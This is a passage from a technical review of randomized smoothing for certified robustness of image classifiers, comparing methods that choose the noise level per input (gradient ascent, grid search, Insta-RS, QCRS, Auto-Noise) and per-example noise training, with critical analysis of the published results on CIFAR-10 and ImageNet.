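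(The published listing also copies σ into the noise before the loop starts, so as printed it would test the network at σ₀ in every step and update only the factor in front. Another line would stop the listing with an error, so the experiments must have used somewhat different code.)

Networks trained with plain Gaussian augmentation behave differently on CIFAR-10. When σ starts at 0.12, 1.2% of images already have a certified radius of 1.0 after 100 steps. For these images, σ must have risen about seven times as fast as the steady rate, so single-sample slopes must sometimes be very large. More steps improve accuracy at radius 0.5 only a little, while accuracy at radius 0 keeps falling. The SmoothAdv networks lose almost no accuracy at radius 0, and the accuracy of the MACER networks even rises slightly with K. Choosing K for a Gaussian-augmentation network therefore means balancing accuracy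 on unaltered images against larger radii.

Alfarra and colleagues also compared the ascent with a grid search on SmoothAdv networks. They allowed each method 200 evaluations per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, so the ascent could take 100 steps. The grid covered σ from 0 to 1, with 1, 2, 4 or 10 samples at each candidate. The grid search did worse than a global σ, though more samples per candidate helped. They conclude that σ needs to be optimized carefully.

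The comparison with grid search does not isolate the benefit of gradients. Picking the largest of many noisy estimates favours candidates overestimated by chance, and the grid included noise levels far above any used in training. During the ascent, σ rises steadily but by only 0.02 in 100 steps. Much of the ascent's advantage could come from staying close to σ₀, and a grid confined to the same narrow range would have tested this.

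### The ℓ1 version

The same search works for other kinds of noise if the radius has a formula that can be differentiated. Alfarra and colleagues applied it to perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. They used a certificate that Yang and colleagues derived in 2020, in which the noise on each pixel is uniform between −λ and λ. The ℓ1 radius is

R₁ = λ · (p_A − p_B).

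The search now adjusts the half-width λ and again uses average softmax outputs in place of the probabilities. Alfarra and colleagues kept the other settings the same and started λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| ℓ1 radius | CIFAR-10, fixed width | CIFAR-10, per-input width | ImageNet, fixed width | ImageNet, per-input width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 78% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 67% | 70% |
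| 1.0 | 46% | 58% | 0% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| ACR | 0.775 | 0.946 | 0.683 | 0.729 |

Since p_A − p_B is at most 1, the ℓ1 radius cannot exceed λ, however many samples the user draws. This limit probably explains the jump from 0% to 46% on ImageNet. With λ = 1.0, no image can quite reach a certified radius of 1.0, but very slightly wider noise is enough for images whose noisy copies nearly all receive the same label. The 46% for fixed noise on CIFAR-10 at the same radius would require a λ above 1.0, so the two baselines may have used different widths. At radius 0.5, well below the limit for the widest noise, the gains are seven points on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, close to those for ℓ2 perturbations.

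## Test-time search without gradients

Unlike gradient ascent, a search can do without the network's derivatives by measuring the radius at several noise levels and comparing the results.

### Grid search

The simplest search certifies the image in full at every noise level σ on a fixed list and keeps the σ with the largest radius. It works regardless of how the radius changes with σ. It can miss the best σ only if that value lies between two values on the list or outside their range.

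Computing time grows in proportion to the number of levels. Kung and Chen measured 155.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a grid of 24 levels, compared with 6.5 seconds for one certification. On ImageNet, 11 levels at 110 seconds each would take 20 minutes per image, or about a week for the usual 500 test images. *RRISE* estimates 1,500 GPU-hours for the full validation set, which would become 16,500 with 11 levels.

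Reporting the largest of many certified radii also weakens the statistical guarantee. Each certification has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating its radius, so the chance that at least one of 24 does so can reach 2.4%. Dividing α by 24 restores the original confidence but lowers the sampling cap from 3.81σ to 3.72σ. Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to choose σ with one small set of samples and then certify at that σ with a fresh, large set. A bad choice of σ then reduces the certified radius but does not make the final estimate less reliable. The three searches below all work this way.

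### Insta-RS: searching from both ends

In *Insta-RS*, the candidate noise levels are σ = 0.25√k for k = 1 to 16, so their variances are equally spaced. Because the variances of independent Gaussian noises add, moving up one candidate amounts to smoothing an already smoothed classifier once more with σ = 0.25. The noise levels are 0.25, 0.35, 0.43, 0.50 and so on up to 1.00, with gaps that shrink from 0.10 to 0.03. Thirteen of the sixteen are 0.50 or higher, which leaves little choice for images that need light noise.

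At each candidate it visits, the algorithm averages the network's softmax outputs over 500 noisy copies and estimates the radius as σ·Φ⁻¹ of the largest average. One search moves up from k = 1, and another moves down from k = 16. Each continues as long as the estimated radius does not fall. The algorithm then keeps the stopping point with the larger estimate.

Two starting points help when a curve has two peaks. The upward search stops at the left peak and the downward search at the right one, and comparing the two identifies the higher one. Neither search can reach a third peak between those peaks.

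Chen and colleagues report an average of 7.6 search steps per image, against 16 for the grid search that Wang and colleagues used, with almost the same ACR (1.087 and 1.085). This saving is puzzling because, on a curve with one peak, the two searches in Chen and colleagues' method meet at the peak and together visit all 16 candidates. Either the searches stopped at different candidates on many images, because the curve had several peaks or sampling error produced a false dip, or the average counts the steps of only one search.

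Testing fewer candidates saves little computation overall. With 500 copies per candidate, testing all 16 takes 8,000 forward passes and testing 7.6 takes 3,800, while the final certification takes 100,000. Nearly all of the advantage over a full grid search comes from using only 500 copies per candidate. Kung and Chen say Insta-RS needs the most computation of the methods they discuss, but they give no timing for it, and these counts suggest that it needs about as much as their own method.

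The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for existing networks on 500 images. In each cell, the first number is for the global σ and the second is for the per-input σ.

| Dataset | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | ACR | Gain in ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation, σ = 0.50 | 66.8% → 57.6% | 45.8% → 51.8% | 24.8% → 34.6% | 0% → 1.6% | 0.555 → 0.634 | 14.23% |
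| CIFAR-10 | MACER, σ = 1.00 | 45.0% → 46.4% | 37.6% → 41.8% | 32.6% → 34.0% | 18.0% → 18.8% | 0.793 → 0.834 | 5.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv, σ = 1.00 | 46.4% → 47.5% | 40.9% → 41.8% | 30.6% → 31.4% | 19.8% → 20.0% | 0.811 → 0.836 | 3.08% |
| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation, σ = 1.00 | 44% → 32% | 38% → 31% | 33% → 25% | 19% → 23% | 0.863 → 0.889 | 3.01% |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv, σ = 1.00 | 40% → 39% | 37% → 38% | 34% → 35% | 27% → 27% | 1.003 → 1.056 | 5.28% |

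The MACER and SmoothAdv networks for CIFAR-10 start at the top of the candidate range, so the search can only lower their σ. Their gains are small, but they come from a better fit to individual images, not from a higher sampling cap. The Gaussian-augmentation network starts at 0.50, so its σ can also rise. It gains the most ACR but loses nine points of accuracy on unaltered images. Like the gradient ascent, the search doesn't hold the top class fixed, so it can select a higher σ at which the top class is wrong.

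With Gaussian augmentation on ImageNet, the search does not clearly improve on the global σ, which certifies more images at every reported radius up to 1.5. ACR still rises by 3%, because the share of images certified at radius 3.0 goes from 11% to 20%. This suggests that σ rose above 1.00 for many images. Chen and colleagues list the candidate range only for CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet range may have been wider.

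### QCRS: bisection on the sign of the slope

Kung and Chen's method, Quasiconcavity-based Randomized Smoothing (QCRS), appeared at AAAI 2024. It relies on their finding that at least 90% of the curves they tested had a single peak. If a curve has one peak, the sign of its slope at any σ shows which side the peak is on, so the search can discard the other side.

The algorithm takes the midpoint σ of the current range and computes

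R(σ + τ) − R(σ − τ),

with τ = 0.05 and each radius estimated from 500 noisy copies. If the difference is positive, the algorithm keeps the right half of the range, and if it is negative, the left half. It stops when the range is no wider than 0.01 and takes the midpoint of what remains.

Suppose the search range is 0.12 to 0.50, the image's curve peaks at σ = 0.33, and every measured sign is correct:

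| Halving | σ tested | Sign | Remaining range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | + | 0.310 to 0.500 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0.405 | − | 0.310 to 0.405 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.358 | − | 0.310 to 0.358 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.334 | − | 0.310 to 0.334 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.322 | + | 0.322 to 0.334 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 0.328 | + | 0.328 to 0.334 | 0.006 |

The search returns 0.331. In general, if σ_t is the midpoint that the algorithm tests at halving t and σ* is the peak, then

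|σ_t − σ*| ≤ (σ_max − σ_min)/2^t.

For this range and t = 6, the bound is 0.38/64, or about 0.006. Each halving takes 1,000 forward passes, so the search adds about 6,000 passes to the 100,000 used for certification. A grid would need more than 60 levels for the same spacing.

The bound assumes that the sign is that of the slope exactly at σ. The algorithm compares two points 0.10 apart, and when these lie on opposite sides of the peak, the sign shows only which point is lower. On a lopsided peak, the search can therefore settle about 0.05 away from the top. This is usually harmless. In the slab example, using σ = 0.25 instead of 0.30 reduces the certified radius only from 0.91 to 0.89.

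A wrong sign does more harm early in the search than late, because the algorithm never returns to a half it has discarded. In the slab example, comparing σ = 0.45 with σ = 0.55 using 500 copies for each gives the wrong sign about one time in five. Kung and Chen found that signs were stable above 500 copies, which suggests that real curves are often steeper than the one in this example.

They estimate that 98.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 95.6% of ImageNet images should reach the best σ. They get these figures by raising the average share of correct slope signs (99.77% and 99.11%, respectively) to the fifth power, because they expect five halvings. But they measured those signs with 100,000 copies per radius, 200 times as many as the search uses, so the true success rates are probably lower.

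Small samples also shift the peak. Even if all 500 copies agree, the certified radius is only 2.21σ, compared with 3.81σ if all 100,000 agree. This lower cap makes light noise look worse than it is. For the slab, the curve measured with 500 copies peaks near σ = 0.4, where the final certified radius is about 0.88.

If a curve has two peaks, the convergence bound no longer applies to the best σ. Suppose the radius peaks at 0.6 when σ = 0.20, dips, and peaks again at 0.5 when σ = 0.42. If the curve is already rising again at the first midpoint, 0.31, the search discards the left half, which contains the higher peak, and converges just as quickly to the lower one.

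### Flat stretches and the final comparison

At noise levels where an image has no certificate, both measured radii are zero, so their difference has no sign. Kung and Chen's algorithm handles this by recording which half it kept last and moving in the opposite direction. If it has not moved yet, it moves left, towards less noise. Reversing makes sense when the last move followed a measured slope, because a search that has followed a rising curve to the right and then finds a radius of zero must have passed the peak.

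As printed, however, the rule also reverses direction after a move made where the radius was flat. For example, an image might have a certificate only below σ = 0.35, with a search range of 0.25 to 1.00. The radius is zero around the first midpoint, 0.625, so the search moves left. The radius is also zero around the next midpoint, 0.44, so the rule sends the search back to the right, into a range where the image has no certificate. A rule that kept moving left until the measured radius was positive would avoid this.

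The search ends by comparing its chosen σ with the original σ₀ and keeping the one with the larger radius. This limits the harm from a second peak or a wrong sign, but it cannot help the image in the last example if σ₀ is 0.50, because the radius is zero there too. The comparison must use few samples, since a second full certification would double the running time and Kung and Chen measured an increase of only 7%.

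### What QCRS gains

Kung and Chen tested networks trained with Gaussian augmentation, a 110-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the ACR.

| Dataset | Training σ | Global σ | Grid search | QCRS | Gain over global σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.270 | 0.378 | 0.400 | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.492 | 0.509 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.538 | 0.633 | 0.658 | 22% |
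| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.477 | slightly below QCRS | 0.541 | 13% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.733 | slightly below QCRS | 0.805 | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, the average time per image was 6.50 seconds with the global σ, 6.96 seconds with QCRS and 155.8 seconds with grid search.

Kung and Chen attribute most of the gain to images that had hit the sampling cap. This is plausible at σ = 0.12, where the cap of 0.46 would keep the ACR below 0.46 even if the network classified every image correctly. It does not fit their certified accuracies for σ = 0.50, where the cap is 1.90:

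| Radius | Global σ | Grid search | QCRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55% | 58% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 51% | 54% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 30% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 12% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4% | 2% |

The largest gains are at radii of 0.25 to 1.0, far below the cap. More than 90% of the increase in ACR comes from radii that the original σ could in principle certify. For this network, the search mostly helps images whose top-class probability was too low at σ = 0.50.

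QCRS may beat an exhaustive grid search by chance. Kung and Chen ran the grid search on only 200 CIFAR-10 images, so the ACR has a standard error of around 0.04. If they tested QCRS on a larger set, a difference of 0.02 means little. The advantages of bisection don't explain these results well. A coarse grid can skip over a peak, but if 24 levels cover the range from 0.25 to 1.00, no peak inside it is more than 0.016 from a grid point, and an error that small barely changes the radius. Kung and Chen add that bisection makes a wider and finer search practical, because one more halving doubles the range or the precision, while a grid needs twice as many levels. But a wider range should help most at large radii, where the grid search certifies more images.

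The search settings affect the result. With the σ = 0.50 network on 200 CIFAR-10 images, raising the upper limit of the search range from 0.8 to 1.9 increased the ACR from 0.619 to 0.638. The distance between the two points used to estimate the slope mattered more. With a search range of 0.12 to 1.7, a distance of 0.05 gave an ACR of 0.572, presumably because sampling error obscured the slope, while distances of 0.1 to 0.4 gave about 0.64.

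The best σ for this network averages 0.36 for cats and deer and 0.84 for cars. Kung and Chen suggest that the car class's region may be unbounded, so the certified radius for cars keeps growing with σ. If so, an upper limit on σ that suits cars could cause other images to be misclassified as cars, much as the slab's inner class is misclassified at σ = 3.

Kung and Chen also tried fixing one σ per class in advance for the task of deciding only whether an image belongs to that class. Using each class's average best σ instead of 0.50 raised the ACR from 0.250 to 0.337 for cats and from 0.217 to 0.302 for deer. Nine of the ten classes benefited; the exception was cars, because the larger σ caused some of them to be misclassified.

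### Auto-Noise: a small sample at every candidate

*Adversarially Trained Models with Test-Time Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Nandy, Saha and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that makes no assumptions about the curve. The revision that contains the search cites work from June 2022, so the search is about a year newer than the paper's date suggests.

Auto-Noise certifies the image at eight noise levels (0.12, 0.25, 0.37, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.87 and 1.0) with 1,000 copies each. It picks the level with the largest radius and certifies again at that level with 100,000 copies. The small samples understate every radius, but Nandy and colleagues argue that they still allow a fair comparison between noise levels. The search adds 8,000 forward passes, or 8%, to the final certification.

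The comparison again somewhat favours heavier noise, because 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most 2.46σ. In the slab example, Auto-Noise would usually choose σ = 0.37, which gives a certified radius of 0.90, but sampling error would often make it choose σ = 0.50, which gives 0.83. Nandy and colleagues acknowledge that 1,000 copies may be too few to identify the best level reliably.

They mainly study adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed images rather than noisy ones and classify noisy images badly. This is partly because the batch-normalization layers rescale internal signals using averages recorded during training. Nandy and colleagues re-measure these averages on noisy images and then freeze the network. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this raised one network's accuracy on noisy images from 0.9% to 47.3%. Auto-Noise then compares eight adapted copies of the network,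 one per noise level, so the base classifier changes along with σ.

In the next table, the first number in each cell is for σ = 0.5 and the second is for Auto-Noise. The adversarially trained networks are adapted in both cases.

| Dataset | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 62.1% → 79.5% | 20.8% → 36.0% | 0% → 7.0% | 0.494 → 0.821 |
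| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 57.6% → 61.3% | 37.6% → 43.5% | 0% → 21.9% | 0.733 → 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 53.8% → 62.0% | 37.4% → 42.8% | 0% → 24.7% | 0.721 → 1.102 |
| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation | 68.2% → 71.4% | 38.8% → 42.8% | 0% → 2.6% | 0.811 → 0.880 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial training | 50.2% → 66.6% | 36.4% → 45.6% | 0% → 23.6% | 0.711 → 1.148 |

The 79.5% accuracy in the first row looks too high. On single images, the same network has an accuracy of 66.7% without noise, 69.1% at σ = 0.25 and 61.2% at σ = 0.5. To reach 79.5%, the largest radius would have to belong to the correct class for many images that the network gets wrong at most noise levels. Insta-RS lost nine points of accuracy on a network trained in the same way. A selection that used the true labels could produce that accuracy, but the procedure that Nandy and colleagues describe does not use them.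 On ImageNet, the 9% gain in ACR for Gaussian augmentation is close to the 10% that Kung and Chen found for a network trained at the same σ.

### Varying the number of samples instead

Some methods with similar names don't adapt σ to each input. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same noise level for every image and varies the number of noisy copies to save time while limiting the loss of certified radius.

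The user sets the largest acceptable loss of radius, for example 0.05 compared with using 100,000 copies. The method then computes a table of the smallest sufficient sample size for each value of p_A. For a new image, it draws 1,000 copies, computes a confidence interval for p_A, looks up both ends of the interval in the table and uses the larger sample size. At σ = 1.00, an image with p_A = 0.8 needs about 5,000 copies, while an image whose copies all agree needs about 82,000, because its radius depends on the sampling cap.

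For 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1.00, this cut the certification time from 962 to 250 minutes, with an ACR of 0.958. Giving every image the same reduced number of copies took equally long and gave an ACR of 0.917. The method can also shift copies to the images that benefit most. With up to 500,000 copies per image and an average of 83,000, the ACR was 1.005, compared with 0.967 when every image received 83,000.

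Extra copies cannot replace a better-suited σ, but a user can adjust both by choosing σ with a few thousand copies and then setting the size of the final sample based on the image's p_A at that σ.

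## Training the base classifier for varying noise

The searches above change σ but leave the network unchanged. Cohen and colleagues instead kept the smoothing noise at σ = 0.50 and trained base classifiers with different amounts of noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the training noise differed from 0.50, and too little training noise seemed to reduce it more than too much did.

The best σ for an image therefore depends on the network as well as the image. The image's sigma-radius curve depends on how often the network classifies its noisy copies correctly, so a network trained at σ = 0.25 gives a different curve from one trained at σ = 1.00. A search that moves σ away from the training level also creates the mismatch that Cohen and colleagues measured. Raising σ is riskier than lowering it, because the inputs then contain more noise than the network was trained on.

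The obvious remedy is to train the network on the noise levels that the search will later choose. Cohen and colleagues' argument for training with noise carries over to this case. The aim is to maximize, for each training image x with label c, the log-probability that f returns c for a noisy copy. Replacing the network's hard decision with its softmax output F_c gives log E[F_c(x + ε)], and Jensen's inequality gives

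log E[F_c(x + ε)] ≥ E[log F_c(x + ε)].

The right-hand side is the negative of the usual training loss on noisy images, so reducing that loss raises a lower bound on the quantity of interest. Each image has its own term in the sum, so the argument holds even if σ differs between images. Choosing σ for each image is difficult in practice because the best value changes as the network learns.

### One update of σ per epoch

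Alfarra and colleagues store a separate σ for every training image. Each time an image appears in a batch, they update its σ with one step of their gradient ascent, then take an ordinary training step on the network at the new noise level. The next epoch (one pass through the training set) starts from the stored σ. The training step can use Gaussian augmentation, SmoothAdv or MACER.

On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation, Alfarra and colleagues train the networks for 50 epochs at a fixed σ and then for 150 epochs with updates to σ. On ImageNet, they fine-tune existing networks for 30 epochs. In each cell below, the first number is for using a per-input σ only at test time, and the second is for using it in both training and testing.

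| Dataset | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian augmentation | 77.2% → 79.8% | 47.8% → 50.4% | 27.6% → 29.1% | 1.2% → 1.4% | 0.784 → 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 75.7% → 76.2% | 52.1% → 52.8% | 30.6% → 30.8% | 4.2% → 4.3% | 0.799 → 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | MACER | 79.5% → 82.4% | 52.3% → 52.7% | 30.8% → 31.7% | 4.0% → 3.7% | 0.841 → 0.807 |
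| ImageNet | Gaussian augmentation | 67.8% → 67.4% | 53.6% → 58.4% | 42.0% → 41.8% | 23.4% → 25.0% | 1.257 → 1.319 |
| ImageNet | SmoothAdv | 62.0% → 62.2% | 57.4% → 58.8% | 47.0% → 48.2% | 29.2% → 30.6% | 1.445 → 1.514 |

Most of the gains are smaller than those from choosing σ at test time, and the ACR falls in two rows. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that some inputs that are correct at small radii have a larger radius without the per-example training. Their accuracies are inconsistent with this suggestion. With Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rises at every tabulated radius up to 2.0, which should raise the area under the curve by about 0.03.

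The reported ACRs probably combine several networks and step counts, as they seem to in the test-time results. The results differ when each network is considered separately. For the network that starts at σ = 0.50, the tabulated accuracies imply an ACR of about 0.57 without per-example training and 0.59 with it. For the corresponding MACER network, the ACR is about 0.64 with or without it. Per-example training probably did not make these networks worse, but it did not help them much.

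Even the gain with Gaussian augmentation may have another cause, because the results for 900 or more steps of test-time search may come from different training runs than the earlier results. For the network that starts at σ = 0.25, accuracy at radius 0.5 rises slowly from 47.6% at 400 steps to 48.5% at 800. It then jumps to 50.2% at 900 steps and hardly changes up to 1,500. Accuracy for the other two networks also jumps between 800 and 900 steps. At 800 steps, the gain over test-time search alone is 0.7 points instead of 2.6.

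On ImageNet, the noise levels can barely have changed during training. For an image that the network classifies confidently, σ rises by about 0.0002 per step, so 30 epochs with one step each would raise it from 0.25 to 0.256. Yet accuracy at radius 0.5 rises by 4.8 points with Gaussian augmentation. Much of this gain could come from the 30 extra epochs, and Alfarra and colleagues give no results for a network fine-tuned for the same number of epochs at a fixed σ.

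The MACER results also depend on how many noisy copies the σ search uses. With one copy instead of eight, per-example training reduced the best accuracy at radius 0.5 to 47.0%, compared with 52.3% for the test-time search alone. (An appendix to the paper gives one copy for training in the main results, but the main MACER figures match the detailed results for eight.)

### Insta-RS Train

Chen and colleagues let the noise change much more. In the first stage of Insta-RS Train, every image starts at σ = 0.25. Every ten epochs, the algorithm averages the network's softmax outputs over eight noisy copies and adjusts each image's variance by the following rule:

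- If the smoothed prediction is wrong, the variance goes down by 0.0625, but σ never falls below 0.25.
- If the prediction is right, stays right at the next higher noise level and has a larger radius there, the variance goes up by 0.0625.
- Otherwise the variance stays the same.

This stage lasts 150 epochs, which allows 15 updates to each image's σ. An image's σ can reach 1.00 only if every update raises it. In the second stage, the network trains for another 150 epochs at a much lower learning rate, with each σ fixed at its final value. Unlike a search at test time, the update rule can use the correct label, so it never selects a σ for giving the wrong class a large radius.

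Chen and colleagues tried three combinations: Gaussian augmentation in both stages, Gaussian augmentation followed by SmoothAdv, and SmoothAdv in both. With SmoothAdv, they allowed perturbations of length up to 2σ, where σ is the image's current noise level.

They compare their method with that of Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2021), *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing*. According to Chen and colleagues, this method first trains the network with randomly chosen noise levels. A grid search then finds a σ for each training image separately, and the network fine-tunes at those levels. (The method also stores regions of the input space at test time, which concerns the guarantee and not the training.)

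The results below are for 500 CIFAR-10 images, and every row uses a per-input σ at test time. The figures for Wang and colleagues' method come from Chen and colleagues, who ran a modified version of its code with a noise range of 0.25 to 1.00 and their own test-time search.

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, fixed σ = 0.50 | 57.6% | 51.8% | 34.6% | 1.6% | 0.634 |
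| SmoothAdv, fixed σ = 1.00 | 47.5% | 41.8% | 31.4% | 20.0% | 0.836 |
| Wang and colleagues, random noise only | 54.6% | 47.2% | 39.4% | 20.0% | 0.934 |
| Wang and colleagues, with fine-tuning | 50.6% | 49.8% | 43.6% | 26.0% | 1.083 |
| Insta-RS Train, Gaussian in both stages | 68.8% | 59.2% | 39.6% | 11.0% | 0.853 |
| Insta-RS Train, Gaussian then SmoothAdv | 61.0% | 55.2% | 43.6% | 19.4% | 0.997 |
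| Insta-RS Train, SmoothAdv in both stages | 70.1% | 62.6% | 47.8% | 20.4% | 1.087 |

These gains are far larger than those of Alfarra and colleagues. With Gaussian augmentation, per-example noise raises the ACR from 0.634 to 0.853 and accuracy on unaltered images from 57.6% to 68.8%. The best network combines the accuracy of light noise with the radii of heavy noise, labeling 70% of unaltered images correctly and certifying 20% at radius 2.0.

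With SmoothAdv, much of the gain depends on adapting the attack to each image. When Chen and colleagues instead allowed perturbations up to length 2 for every image, the ACR of their best network fell from 1.087 to 0.898 and its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 70.1% to 49.0%. For an image with σ = 0.25, that limit is eight times the noise level, which may have made the perturbed images too hard to learn from. The second stage contributes little by comparison, raising the ACR from 1.072 to 1.087.

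Chen and colleagues' best model outperforms all the baselines up to radius 1.25. Wang and colleagues' network certifies more images at every tabulated radius from 1.5 upwards, although Chen and colleagues write that their model is consistently better than all the baselines. The two models have almost the same ACR (1.087 and 1.083) but suit quite different uses. Wang and colleagues' network labels only half of the unaltered images correctly, but it certifies nearly all of those to a radius of at least 0.5.

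Insta-RS Train needs much less computation than a grid search over the training set. It assigned the noise levels in 2.06 hours on four graphics processors, while the grid search took 32.92 hours.

### Does the noise reinforce itself?

Per-example training could create a feedback loop. An image that the network classifies easily receives more noise. The network then trains on noisier copies of that image, which raises the top-class probability at high σ and moves the peak of the image's sigma-radius curve to the right, so the next update can raise σ again. A difficult image keeps a low σ, and the network is not trained to recognize it under heavier noise.

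Alfarra and colleagues' results suggest that per-example training may teach a network to tolerate the higher noise levels that a longer search reaches. For a network trained with ordinary Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, lengthening the search from 100 to 900 steps lowers accuracy at radius 0 from 73.2% to 67.2%. After per-example training, the same change lowers it only from 75.0% to 74.6%.

But over the 150 epochs of that training, σ rises by only about 0.03 for a confidently classified image, compared with about 0.18 over 900 steps at test time. A likelier explanation is that per-example training makes the test-time search for σ steadier. With the ordinary network, 1.8% of images already have a certified radius of 1.25 after 100 steps, so σ must have jumped for some of them. After per-example training, no image reaches this radius until 400 steps, which is when a steady rise in σ first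 lifts the sampling cap above 1.25. If σ no longer jumps erratically, fewer images end up at noise levels where the network misclassifies them.

In Insta-RS Train, σ can quadruple, so a loop could matter much more. The results are consistent with a loop, but also with the simpler explanation that a network benefits from training on many noise levels, regardless of which image gets which. Wang and colleagues' first phase comes close to testing this explanation, since it assigns noise at random. It reaches an ACR of 0.934, well above the 0.836 of the SmoothAdv network trained with a fixed σ, but the comparison is loose because other training details may differ. A cleaner test would shuffle the final noise levels among the training images and train again. If the gain remained, matching noise to images would not be its cause.

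A rise in ACR is weak evidence in either case. Sun and colleagues reached the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at the time by discarding hard inputs during training and pushing p_A extremely close to 1 on easy ones. Per-example noise could have a similar effect, since training then targets large radii only where they are easy to get. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning partly fits this pattern, because it raises the ACR by 0.149 while accuracy on unaltered images falls by four points. Insta-RS Train does not fit it, because its best network beats both fixed-noise networks in the table at small radii as well as large ones.

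Training can also adapt to each image at a fixed noise level σ. Jeong, Kim and Shin vary how much robustness the training loss requires for each example.

### The same search on different networks

Even without retraining, the gain from a per-input σ depends on how the network was trained. Kung and Chen applied their bisection search, QCRS, to CIFAR-10 networks trained with Gaussian augmentation and with MACER. The table gives the ACR. (The figures for Gaussian augmentation differ slightly from those in their main comparison.)

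| Training σ | Training | Global σ | QCRS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.423 | 0.512 | 21% |
| 0.25 | MACER | 0.518 | 0.715 | 38% |
| 0.50 | Gaussian augmentation | 0.534 | 0.662 | 24% |
| 0.50 | MACER | 0.669 | 0.786 | 18% |

At σ = 0.25, QCRS helps the MACER network almost twice as much as the other one, but at σ = 0.50 it helps the MACER network less. The sampling cap probably explains part of this. MACER rewards large radii, so more of its images should be near the cap, where only a higher σ can increase their radius. In Alfarra and colleagues' experiments with a smaller network at σ = 0.25, MACER certified 28% of images at radius 0.75, compared with 23% for Gaussian augmentation. That radius is not far below the cap of 0.95. At σ = 0.50 the cap is 1.90, and even the MACER network certified only 7.5% of images at radius 1.75.

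Chen and colleagues' search added only 5% for MACER networks trained at σ = 1.00, although it could not raise σ above 1.00. A large percentage gain can therefore result from an original noise level that was too low for the network rather than from an especially good search.

In the table, QCRS with Gaussian augmentation reaches an ACR of 0.512 and 0.662, and MACER with a global σ reaches 0.518 and 0.669. For someone with an existing network, searching for σ with QCRS therefore gives about the same ACR as switching to MACER. The search adds 7% to the time per certification but requires no new training run. Using both methods gives the highest ACR at each noise level.

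### Classes with small regions

The best σ also differs between classes. For Kung and Chen's Gaussian-augmentation network trained at σ = 0.50, the averages are as follows, with the spread within each class:

| Class | Best σ | Class | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.84 ± 0.41 | Dogs | 0.50 ± 0.17 |
| Trucks | 0.61 ± 0.14 | Ships | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| Airplanes | 0.53 ± 0.21 | Birds | 0.37 ± 0.10 |
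| Frogs | 0.53 ± 0.08 | Cats | 0.36 ± 0.11 |
| Horses | 0.53 ± 0.12 | Deer | 0.36 ± 0.10 |

If the spreads are standard deviations, differences between classes account for a little under 40% of the variance in the best σ, and differences between images of the same class account for the rest. Using one σ per class would capture a useful part of the variation.

Deer may need lighter noise than cars because other classes surround them in more directions. Suppose a class has flat walls at distance 1 from x on both sides, as in the slab example, but in m perpendicular directions instead of one. All m components of the noise have to stay between their walls, so

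p_A = (2Φ(1/σ) − 1)^m.

This probability falls below one half at σ = 1.48 when m = 1, at σ = 0.55 when m = 10, and at σ = 0.37 when m = 100. The tolerable noise is four times as large for m = 1 as for m = 100, even though the nearest wall is equally far away in all three cases.

The region where the smoothed classifier predicts the class shrinks before it disappears. For example, the slab's edge moves inwards from 1 to 0.67 at σ = 1.3. The smoothed classifier assigns the lost space to the surrounding class, which may be cars in Kung and Chen's network.

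At noise levels well above those in training, a network still has to assign some label to images that are mostly noise. That label may differ from one network to another, and it need not have anything to do with what cars look like. In the measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues, 68% of ships kept their correct label at σ = 1, but in Kung and Chen's network the best σ for ships is only 0.42. The two figures measure different things, so the contrast is at most weak evidence that the label depends on the network. Training several networks from different random starts and comparing their class averages would show how much of the differences in the table come from the classes and how much from Kung and Chen's particular network.

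Training on noisy images of a class, such as deer, can enlarge the region that the classifier assigns to that class. Per-example training may enlarge the regions least for the classes that need it most, because their images receive the least noise.

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Denoised smoothing avoids much of the mismatch between training and test noise. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy first, so the classifier receives approximately clean images at every noise level and does not need separate training for each σ.

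A diffusion model is well suited to be the denoiser because its own training already covers a wide range of noise levels. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it gradually. To learn this, the network practises on images of the form

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step t to nearly 0 at the last. The network receives t along with the noisy image, so it knows how much noise to remove.

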